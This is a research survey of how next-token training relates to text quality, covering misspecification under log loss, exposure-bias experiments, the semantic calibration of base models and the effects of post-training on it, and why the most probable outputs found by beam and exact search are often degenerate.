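Model A writes a faulty row for one prompt in a thousand and model B for one in twenty-five, yet training selects model B. On a rare prompt, model A loses 1 bit at every toss, or 100 bits over a 100-toss row, although the row is usually wrong within the first toss or two. Model B loses 0.32 bits on a common prompt, regardless of the row's length. Training would therefore select model A for rows of up to 64 tosses and model B for longer rows. If we make the common prompts more frequent, model B can write up to about 0.62·T times as many faulty rows of T tosses as model A and still be selected, which is 62 times as many at 100 tosses.

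No error in this example makes a later one more likely, because model B makes at most one mistake, on the first toss, and then continues correctly. The result gets worse with length because log loss heavily penalises a model for missing something that people write, which is the feature Huszár criticised. If model A gave tails a probability of zero on the rare prompts, its log loss would be infinite, and training would select any model with a finite loss over it.

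Misspecification does not always have this effect. Foster and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on length when the best model is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure that becomes very large if the model gives some real text far too little probability. Model A is very far from the truth by this measure because it gives the correct row on a rare prompt a probability of 2^−100.

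Changing the per-token loss does not always avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimises a sum of per-token losses has a worst case in which its squared Hellinger distance is of order T times that of the best model. The proof is a limited guide to practice because it uses models with separate parameters for each position, which transformers do not have. Also, the best model's squared distance in the proof is only 2^−T, so even T times as much is negligible for a long text.

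A slower method, the ρ-estimator, keeps its error within a constant factor of the best model's at any text length, apart from the error due to limited training data. It compares every pair of models on whole texts and limits the effect of any one text to one point. In the example, model A loses an average of 0.001 points on the rare prompts and model B loses 0.011 on the common prompts, so the method selects model A. But searching over pairs of models is impractical for large networks.

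An efficient method with the same guarantee probably does not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues prove this for a simple class of models with fixed features and adjustable weights. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that it is hard to learn parities with noise, which means recovering a hidden rule from corrupted examples. The proof does not rule out a method whose factor grows more slowly than length, such as √T, and it does not cover distillation in which the student can see the teacher's probabilities.

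It is unclear how much this matters for language models. The bound multiplies the best model's error over whole texts by a factor of T, so it is too large to be informative if even the best model in the class differs from human writing in most long texts. Rohatgi and colleagues themselves question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for language-model training.

### Human and model prefixes compared

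He and colleagues tested exposure bias more directly. If it is serious, a model should continue human prefixes better than its own, and the gap should widen as the prefix gets longer. They trained a Transformer-XL base model, a transformer designed for long texts, on half of Wikitext-103. Each test started with 20 words from a human article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 60 words that either came from the article or was written by the model with plain sampling. The model then wrote 20 more words. They scored quality mainly with BLEU, which here measured how many three-word sequences the continuations shared with human text.

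BLEU does not measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so the researchers also compared next-word probabilities. This requires a known true distribution, so they used a trained 16-layer model in its place. They generated a training set from that model, trained a 4-layer model on it, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-word predictions.

The table gives the results as ratios. For quality, the ratio is the score after human prefixes divided by the score after the other kind of prefix. For divergence, where the 16-layer model's text replaces human text, the ratio is the divergence after the other kind of prefix divided by the divergence after the 16-layer model's prefixes. In both cases, a ratio above 1 means that the prefix from the true distribution was better.

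| Measure and prefix | 20 words | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, model's own prefix | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 1.001 |
| Quality, shuffled prefix | 1.059 | 1.070 | 1.082 | 1.093 | 1.102 |
| Divergence, model's own prefix | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Divergence, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.869 | 1.869 | 1.886 |

The model did almost as well after its own prefixes as after human ones, and the gap did not widen with length. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered its performance far more than using its own prefixes did.

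Human raters found much the same. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations at 3.74 after 20-word human prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own prefixes. With 60-word prefixes, the ratings were 3.61 and 3.59. Both gaps are smaller than the margin of error. Ratings for consistency with the preceding text differed more, by 0.12 points at 20 words and 0.13 at 60. Part of that difference may reflect the prefix, since a good continuation can seem inconsistent if the text before it is muddled.

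The researchers also observed what they call self-recovery. They gave the model a shuffled prefix, let it write, and then measured its performance. The longer it had been writing, the less the shuffling hurt its performance. Even after a prefix of random words, its output had recognisable sentence structure. In the published version, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021), they hypothesise that this ability counteracts exposure bias.

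They offer another reason to expect little compounding. They constructed a two-word model with a divergence ratio of 1.8 by making its predictions worst after the word it writes most often. They argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model, because training includes many examples of what follows a common word. This argument is convincing for prefixes that people write, but less so for a prefix that nobody would write, like three heads and a tail in the coin example.

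One objection to the experiment is that the prefixes were short. Sixty words is shorter than many paragraphs, and He and colleagues report similar results for 80 and 100 words but give no figures for those lengths. Arora and colleagues measured an excess error of 39 per cent for plain sampling by 512 tokens. If that error built up steadily, it would have been only about 5 per cent after 60 generated tokens. The two experiments may therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, though a steady build-up should have produced an upward trend in the table, which shows none.

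The quality score is also coarse. Completely scrambling a prefix changed it by only 6 to 10 per cent, so it could easily miss subtler damage. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of model-written text, because even after a human prefix, the model reads its own words from the second word of the continuation onwards.

The divergence measure is better on both counts. It covers only the next word, and it nearly doubles when the prefix is scrambled, so a change of 1 to 3 per cent is small. It also avoids the weakness in Arora and colleagues' judging model. The 4-layer model learned from text that the 16-layer model generated, so the 16-layer model's predictions are correct by definition, even after a strange prefix. However, the experiment measures how well one model imitates another rather than how well a model imitates people.

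A ratio of 1 does not mean the text is good, because, as He and colleagues note, a model that ignores its prefix and draws each word independently would pass their test. The scores also do not measure factual accuracy. In one of their samples, the model continued its own text about an Australian air force officer by making him chief flying instructor at "Moth City", where he flew Japanese Zero fighters after the war.

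A ratio of 1 also does not rule out drift. Even if the error per token stays constant, the divergence from human text adds up with length, by the chain rule. The experiment is therefore evidence against compounding over short stretches, while measurements of how entropy grows over longer texts test drift more directly.

### Exposure bias as a failure of generalisation

Even if next-token training can in principle produce the right distribution, models still do badly on some prefixes they generated themselves. Schmidt attributes this to poor generalisation. A model with enough capacity can match its training texts exactly, even though it trains only on human prefixes. It has problems with prefixes it has not seen, as does any learner that has to go beyond its data.

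Schmidt adds that people who complain of exposure bias are usually judging the text by a standard other than likelihood, which they seldom state. Log loss on a test set depends only on the probability the model gives to the texts in that set. If a model gives equal probability to a sensible new sentence and a malformed one, and neither is in the test set, both affect the log loss equally by taking the same amount of probability away from the test sentences, although a reader could easily tell them apart.

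On this view, methods such as scheduled sampling work as regularisation, meaning that they discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. They may therefore improve predictions on human text as well. Consistent with this, Jelassi and colleagues found an improvement in log loss when they trained a model on its own output. Schmidt's method trained recurrent networks on altered versions of human sentences, chosen by a reward based on word similarity. He reports that it generalised better than earlier remedies for exposure bias and also improved generalisation as measured by log likelihood.

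Schmidt's argument assumes the model has enough capacity, so it does not cover misspecification. In the example with two models, training would choose model B even with unlimited data. If poor generalisation is the main cause, models with a lower log loss on unseen human text should stay close to human writing for longer. By Pinsker's inequality, halving the divergence per token doubles the length over which a given guarantee holds.

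## The view that base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers

The guarantees for next-token training cover every property of a text, but they are very weak for real models. Nakkiran and colleagues test a much narrower property. They count a model's sampled answers to a question as the same if they have the same meaning, then check whether the most common answer is right about as often as its share of the samples suggests. They find that base models are remarkably well calibrated in this sense, even though nothing in next-token training refers to what an answer means.

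### Measuring confidence in a meaning

The prompt contains five questions with answers, then the test question. The model answers the test question 50 times by plain sampling. For trivia questions, a post-trained model (Qwen3-14B-Instruct) then reduces each answer to its core and groups the answers that agree. For mathematics, extracting the final number or expression and comparing the strings is usually enough. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. This definition largely follows *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*.

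Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and 30 of its 50 answers name Canberra in some phrasing, 17 name Sydney and 3 name Melbourne. The semantic confidence is 0.6, and Canberra, the most common answer, counts as correct. If 30 answers had named Sydney, the confidence would still be 0.6, but the answer would count as wrong. A single question therefore can't show whether a model is calibrated, so Nakkiran and colleagues use up to 10,000 questions from each set. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 60 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 0.6, and if the two match in the same way at every other confidence level.

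Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of the confidence, and the estimate is too high when the answers are very scattered. For example, the model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays has a true confidence of 0.3 per cent. But among 50 sampled dates, at least two will coincide 97 per cent of the time, which gives a measured confidence of 4 per cent or more. The model would look slightly overconfident although it is perfectly calibrated.

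### Why next-token training might produce it

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. We could improve the model by multiplying the probability of every text with the most common meaning by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. The confidence falls to 0.6, and the relative probabilities of different phrasings of the same answer don't change. The log loss falls by 0.03 bits, as in the single-token case, whether the answer has one word or twenty. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such an easy improvement.

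But a language model writes one token at a time, so it can only make this correction by changing the probabilities of tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + 0.64 × g)

Here g is the chance that the finished answer will have the most common meaning if this token comes next. Suppose that meaning is "Canberra", with a confidence of 0.7. If the answer starts with "Canberra", g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it starts with "Sydney", g is 0 and the factor is 1. If it starts with "It's", that gives no information about which city follows, so g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of "Canberra" falls by a seventh, that of "Sydney" rises by a third, and that of "It's" does not change.

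The correction is therefore easy only if the network can work out g from the first token onward, which means predicting its own distribution of answers before it writes one. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long calculation, where the network may be unable to get the result without writing out the steps.

Only one link in this argument is fully proven. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions, the model is perfectly calibrated for that grouping if and only if no reweighting of this kind would lower its log loss. The proof uses the same idea as Kalai and colleagues' argument about tokens. The loss changes at a rate equal to the confidence minus the accuracy, so if the two are equal, a small reweighting does not lower the loss, and because the loss is convex, neither does a large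 one.

The theorem does not show that training finds such a model. It is an assumption that base models exploit every easy reweighting, though a weaker result supports it. If small networks can carry out a set of corrections, then the best network of a slightly larger size can gain little from them. There is also only partial support for the claim that a model that can predict its own answers can easily make the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the new token probabilities given the values of g, but not that training would find this circuit.

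The fifty-fifty coin model shows that next-token calibration is not enough for semantic calibration. If we group its rows into all heads, all tails and mixed, the model has 99.8 per cent confidence in the mixed group, which is never right. It can't correct this error because it ignores earlier tosses.

The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The argument also covers only the most common answer. If the samples split 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three answers, the argument does not imply that the second answer is right 30 per cent of the time.

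### Short answers, sentences and chains of thought

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematical sets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual sets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Examples in the prompt led the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with written reasoning before the answer (chain of thought).

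Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy, whereas earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improved with model size. The lack of such a trend here fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to answer correctly.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. For example, if 60 per cent of samples reach the right answer on every question and the rest are scattered, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6. The same models were calibrated on the same questions when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence.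 A chain of thought makes a model more accurate by letting it reach answers it could not produce immediately, which is also why it can't predict those answers in advance.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a model. For five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained an adapter for each answer style on GSM8K. Given a question, the adapter had to produce the original model's final answers, correct or not, in the same proportions and without any reasoning. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's distribution of answers and the adapter's.

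The original model was well calibrated where the adapter predicted the answers well. Poor predictions and large calibration errors occurred together in the chain-of-thought cases and in the smallest model when it answered in sentences. That last case is an exception to the rule that size doesn't matter, and it is informative because it involved no chain of thought. Still, the test has only 15 data points from one question set and one model family, and much of the correlation comes from the difference between chain-of-thought answers and the rest.

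### Effects of post-training

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not reward a model for staying calibrated. Suppose one answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right and another has 40 per cent. A model that gives them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52 (0.6² + 0.4²), while one that always gives the first gets 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model's confidence in the first answer towards 1, although its accuracy is 0.6. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, also blame a reward that does not depend on confidence.

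Supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on example responses, still minimises log loss, so the theory predicts that it can preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people or another model preferred. In their November 2025 abstract, they attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning", but in the version for the 2026 ICLR conference they refer more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures".

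Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a Llama-3.1-8B base model through three stages of post-training, using 22,267 factual questions and greedy decoding. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
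|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning doubled the share of errors among confident answers. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors quadrupled, but the number of confident correct answers also doubled. An error share of 8 per cent does not prove overconfidence, because three tokens with an average probability of 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.86, at which a calibrated model would be wrong 14 per cent of the time. The table shows that reliability declines at each stage, but not where the model stops being calibrated.

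Across five pairs of models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 to 0.10 for the base models and 0.26 to 0.40 for the instruction-tuned models. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one of the paper's tables shows the instruction-tuned models with lower accuracy than their base models on these questions and another shows them with higher accuracy. Both tables show a large rise in calibration error.

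Other comparisons mostly find that instruction tuning worsens calibration, with some exceptions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 per cent and calibration error by 13.1 per cent, on average, across six pairs of models. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), where models had to identify what a user wanted, calibration got worse in five of eight pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose error fell from 0.220 to 0.085.

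The evidence on supervised fine-tuning alone is also mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared calibration after the first and last rounds of fine-tuning in 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Calibration was worse after the last round in 110 of them, but only two of those declines were statistically significant. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can seriously harm calibration, and reports that label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less certain targets, reduces the harm.

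These results don't refute Nakkiran and colleagues, since most of the results are based on confidence measures other than the share of samples with the same meaning. The theory also allows for supervised fine-tuning to harm calibration. It predicts calibration only on data like the training data, and only if developers stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that image classifiers are often overconfident because developers tend to train them past that point. Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand example responses, repeated several times, could make it overconfident for the same reason.

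After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence can be misleading before it reasons through a problem but useful afterwards. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained the same post-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three different ways and measured its confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. Before any reasoning, the version trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Its confidence was higher on a randomly chosen solved problem than on a randomly chosen unsolved one only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the original model. When confidence was measured after the reasoning, a vote among the most confident tenth of its solutions was right 62.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for a vote among all of them.

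*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a base model can provide good confidence estimates by scoring the post-trained model's answers. Across five Qwen3 models, the base models' scores did worse than simple agreement among the post-trained model's own samples. A base model can be semantically calibrated and still be poor at judging another model's text, because semantic calibration concerns how a model's own answers are distributed.

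### From one answer to a long text

Nakkiran and colleagues give good evidence that a base model's free-form answers can be calibrated in meaning, whether it answers in a phrase or a full sentence. But without chain of thought, the answers they tested are at most a sentence long. Five examples in the prompt set the format, and only one claim per answer is scored. In an essay, the model also determines which claims to make, and each claim follows text the model itself wrote.

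Even for short answers, semantic calibration describes the most common answer among many samples, whereas a generated essay is a single sample. On questions where a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.7, the most common answer is right 70 per cent of the time, but a single sample gives that answer only 70 per cent of the time. A single sample is therefore right between 49 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on how often the rarer answers are right.

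The proposed mechanism also gives this view less support as texts get longer. A model can hardly predict at the start of an essay what it will claim in the tenth paragraph. It might be able to predict each claim shortly before writing it, but by then the prefix contains text the model wrote. The theorem compares the model with real continuations of real prompts, and no human continuation exists for a strange prefix that only a model would write. For such prefixes, calibration depends on how well the model generalises.

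Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, consider calibration over all possible strings ill-posed because there are far too many and many mean the same thing. They instead map each response to one of a fixed set of outcomes that matter for a task, such as a rating from 0 to 4 or a choice between answering and abstaining. A model is task-calibrated if, whenever it gives a certain distribution over these outcomes, the true outcomes follow that distribution. Semantic calibration is a special case in which the outcomes are meanings and only the most common one has to be calibrated.

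Their experiments used four instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, which were often badly calibrated for their tasks. The researchers fitted a correction on questions with known answers, then chose the response with the lowest expected loss under the corrected distribution. This raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 80 to 90 per cent, but helped much less on TriviaQA. When the task was to rate whether other responses were correct, the corrected method almost never chose the top rating, because the model's own top ratings were too unreliable.

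For long texts, Tomov and colleagues suggest treating each extracted claim as an outcome. But their method needs the same set of possible outcomes for every sample, and they acknowledge that open-ended tasks may not provide one. Suppose that 20 of 50 generated biographies give a birthplace and 30 don't. If all 20 name the same town, the model's confidence in that town could be 1 if we exclude the other 30 biographies, or 0.4 if we include them.

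The closest attempt at a replication with long outputs is by Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, averaging 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the question set. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, while the models' stated confidence and two measures based on token probabilities were not. This seems to contradict the finding that chains of thought and post-training break semantic calibration, since all the models in this part of the study were post-trained. Müller and colleagues left out base models because they did too poorly on the task.

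Two features of the study make the contradiction smaller. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, which is an easier setting than an open question with many possible answers. The main comparison also used the correlation between confidence and accuracy. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time at 50 per cent confidence and 90 per cent at 60 per cent confidence would have a perfect correlation despite being badly underconfident.

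Other work on post-trained models is less encouraging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong on 48 per cent of the GPQA questions where at least 80 per cent of its samples agreed. GPQA is a set of very hard science questions that Müller and colleagues also used. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without a chain of reasoning and found that reasoning made samples more likely to agree on a wrong answer. In base models, by contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found weak but correct majorities.

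Müller and colleagues also scored only the final answer, so a response of 2,000 tokens still counted as one claim. Research that scores long texts claim by claim has mostly aimed to improve post-trained models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method for estimating how reliable possible claims are and committing to only some of them. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason about its confidence in each claim. It also warns that a model can get a low calibration error by giving every claim the same average confidence, which would not help a reader tell true claims from false ones. Neither method shows whether an ordinary base model's claims are calibrated in the middle of a long text.

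A long text also has to be consistent, which semantic calibration does not require. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, tested whether pre-trained models' next-token probabilities respect negation, paraphrase and mutual exclusion. For instance, a model that gives "alcohol" a high probability as the ending of "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should give it a low probability once the "not" is removed. The models did poorly, and on some tests larger models did worse than smaller ones. A model could give 70 per cent confidence both to a statement and to its negation and still be calibrated overall, as long as it was right often enough on other questions with the same confidence to bring the average to 70 per cent. The contradiction might go unnoticed in separate short answers, but a single essay could contain both claims.

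## The view that the fault lies in seeking the most probable text

Nakkiran and colleagues drew their models' answers at random, whereas greedy decoding and beam search look for the most probable text. Several researchers think the real mistake is assuming that this text should be among the best, because a model's probabilities can be accurate even when its most probable text is terrible. The assumption is natural because training raises the probability of human writing.

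### What a search for the mode finds

Beam search can miss the mode, so we can't judge the mode from beam search's output. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) found the exact modes of several translation models. Like base models, these learn by next-token prediction, but they also take a source sentence as input. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so once a partial translation is less probable than the most probable complete one found so far, the search can discard it and everything that starts with it.

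Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most probable German translation under their model was the empty string for 51.8 per cent of 2,169 English sentences. Exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, had a score of 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3, even though it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, and were unhappy that a translation system should need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

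*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found a similar problem in open-ended writing. GPT-2 Large, a base model, continued the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens. The table gives the perplexity of each set of texts under GPT-2 and the share of texts that ended in a repeated phrase.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in repetition |
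|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k with k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus with threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that the tokens people wrote had a typical probability of about 8 per cent. For the tokens chosen by beam search, the figure is 68 per cent. Beam search found text far more probable than human text, but the text was worse. Given a story about talking unicorns, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. With 64 or more candidates, it produced no text.

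Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of text changes with its probability. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations whose log-probabilities were computed with the same GPT-2 model. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap. For a prompt about an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that copied the prompt had −14. Each point on their chart averages only five texts, so the position of the peak is approximate. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the model's plain samples were more probable than text at the peak, so plain sampling rarely produces text in the range where ratings fall.

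### How an accurate model can have a bad mode

Suppose a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, and we toss it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less likely. But there are about 1.4 × 10^28 such sequences, and their combined probability is 8 per cent. The probability of 100 heads is 6.5 × 10^−23, so in practice nobody will ever see it.

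If a coin lands heads with probability .6, a model that gives heads that probability at every toss is exactly right. Over 100 tosses, plain sampling from the model produces sequences like the coin's, while greedy decoding and exact search for the most probable sequence both produce 100 heads. Aboulalaâ uses a similar two-outcome example and adds that a text made of the most likely token at every step is entirely predictable, so it carries almost no information.

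The mode can also be useless. Suppose that 1 per cent of the replies in the training data are blank and the other 99 per cent are spread evenly over a million good replies. Each good reply has a probability of about one in a million, so a blank is about 10,000 times as likely as any one of them. Plain sampling from an exact model returns a blank 1 per cent of the time, but a search for the mode always returns one. Even if only one reply in 100,000 were blank, the blank would still be the mode.

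*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) calls this the bad mode problem. In its example, a small share of the training outputs comes from a set of ten bad texts. If a sentence has 20 good translations, a bad text becomes the mode only when that share exceeds one third. If a scientific paper has 2^100 possible good abstracts, a share of 7.9 × 10^−30 is enough. Longer and more open-ended tasks have more good outputs, so by this argument better training can't be relied on to fix the mode when texts are long.

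Some noise has the opposite effect. Yoshida and colleagues also imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. Samples from an exact model contain ten errors on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives this chance as 10^−100, which is the chance of an error in every word.) But the mode has no errors, because the correct spelling of each word is the most likely one. Searching for the mode helps when errors are scattered and varied like these, but does harm when the same few bad texts keep recurring.

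### Excluding the blanks

If the only problem is that blank outputs are more probable than good text, the most probable text should be good once we exclude blanks. Yoshida and colleagues first found the exact modes of five models.

| Model | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, a base model | 70.7% |
| MarianMT, a Chinese–English translation model | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | 28.7% |
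| Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned for chat | 7.7% |

When base LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) likewise reports that modes are more often empty when the input is more open-ended. In translation, the empty string was the mode more often for long sentences, even though it was less probable for those sentences. The bad mode argument predicts this, because the probability of any single good translation falls even faster with length.

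Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable translation of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bomb in Thailand, the most probable translation of any length was empty, with a log-probability of −7.91. The best 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", with −9.60. Once the length allowed a full sentence, nearly all the results were fluent. Stahlberg and Byrne had earlier found a similar result with longer texts. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on about half of their sentences, compared with 37.0 for beam search.

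Fixing the length is not enough for base LLaMA-7B, because its modes also include copies of the prompt. Exact search was too slow here, so Yoshida and colleagues used a classifier to steer a beam search towards partial texts that were likely to become good responses. Human raters preferred the steered output 55.0 per cent of the time and the ordinary output 30.5 per cent. This is weaker evidence because the classifier was trained on scores for overall quality, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it did more than exclude degenerate text.

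### Rival explanations

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. They therefore doubt that larger models trained on next-token prediction will solve the problem. Grice may be right about conversation, but no such motive is needed to explain the difference, because tossing the biased coin also produces sequences far less probable than the most probable one.

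Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that people expect a text to carry a certain amount of information, measured as minus the log of its probability. Their expected-information hypothesis is that human-like text carries about as much information as the model's own samples do on average, which is the model's entropy. Text with much less seems dull, and text with much more is hard to follow. The biased coin has an entropy of 97 bits per 100 tosses. A sequence with 60 heads carries 97 bits, and one with 100 heads carries 74.

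The researchers tested this on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and news summaries from a fine-tuned BART. They generated texts with several decoding methods and had five people rate each one. The information content of human texts and the best-rated model texts clustered around the model's entropy, while that of the worst-rated texts tended to be much lower. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than the rest.

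But a text can carry the right amount of information and still be bad. A run of 60 heads followed by 40 tails carries exactly the expected 97 bits, yet no one would mistake it for random flips of this coin. Similarly, a story could reach the right total by combining a dull loop with a burst of gibberish. The hypothesis is also compatible with the bad mode argument, because most plain samples from an exact model carry roughly the expected amount of information.

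The remaining explanation is that the models are wrong. The most useful evidence for separating this from the bad mode argument comes from *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022). Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar trained the same network design to translate, where each sentence has many valid outputs, and to correct grammar, where it has few. Translation got worse when beam search kept more than four candidates, but grammar correction did not get worse with wider beams. In grammar correction, beam search always found the mode when it kept more than ten candidates. On average, the grammar model gave its best correction a probability of 40 per cent.

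So the network design alone doesn't cause bad modes, and the number of valid outputs matters a lot. Yoshida and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which adding untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data made translation models degenerate more under search. Both findings fit the bad mode argument.

They don't rule out errors in the models, though. Stahlberg and colleagues also found that models spread their probability too widely on tasks with many valid outputs. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger translation model gave a blank the highest probability for only 25.8 per cent of sentences, half the share for the smaller model. If the blanks came entirely from the data, a better fit to the same data would not remove them. But the larger model came from a separate competition entry, so its training data may have differed. A more direct test would compare the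 probability a model gives to a blank with the share of blanks in its training data.

*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) mostly defends the models. Eikema and Aziz found that samples from translation models reproduce various statistics of human translations well, while beam search outputs depart from them. The most likely translations had so little probability that Eikema and Aziz consider the mode "essentially arbitrary". They recommend decision rules that use the whole distribution, such as choosing the candidate most similar to the model's other samples on average.

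This defence does not apply to GPT-2's longer texts. Plain sampling adds no error of its own, yet the text it produced from GPT-2 had nearly twice the perplexity of human text, so GPT-2's probabilities must also be inaccurate.

### The rationale for nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues blame the poor results of plain sampling on the many improbable tokens that truncation removes, which they call the "unreliable tail". One plain sample about stranded whales mentioned a migration of "umidauda", a word that GPT-2 had made up. They add that once unlikely tokens are in the context, it is hard to get back to human-like text, which is the exposure-bias argument again.

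Nucleus sampling addresses both problems by drawing tokens at random, which avoids the mode, and by cutting off the tail. With a threshold of 0.95, it removes at most 5 per cent of the probability at each step. If it removed the full 5 per cent each time, plain sampling would draw about ten tokens from the removed part in a text of 200 tokens.

Top-k sampling also removes the tail, but it keeps the same number of tokens at every step. If only one or two tokens fit, a k of 40 lets in dozens of bad candidates, and rescaling makes each of them more likely. If hundreds fit, the same k excludes most of them. Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens in the first case and more in the second.

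Holtzman and colleagues compared sampling methods on HUSE, a score for quality and diversity that is close to 1 when a classifier can hardly tell model text from human text. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, only slightly above top-k with a large k (640) at 0.94, while plain sampling scored 0.67. The scores for the truncation methods may be too favourable, because the researchers mixed in some of the original distribution to keep those scores from falling almost to zero. In a larger study with nearly 10,000 rated samples, Zhang and colleagues found that nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered most, while all methods performed similarly when diversity was the priority.

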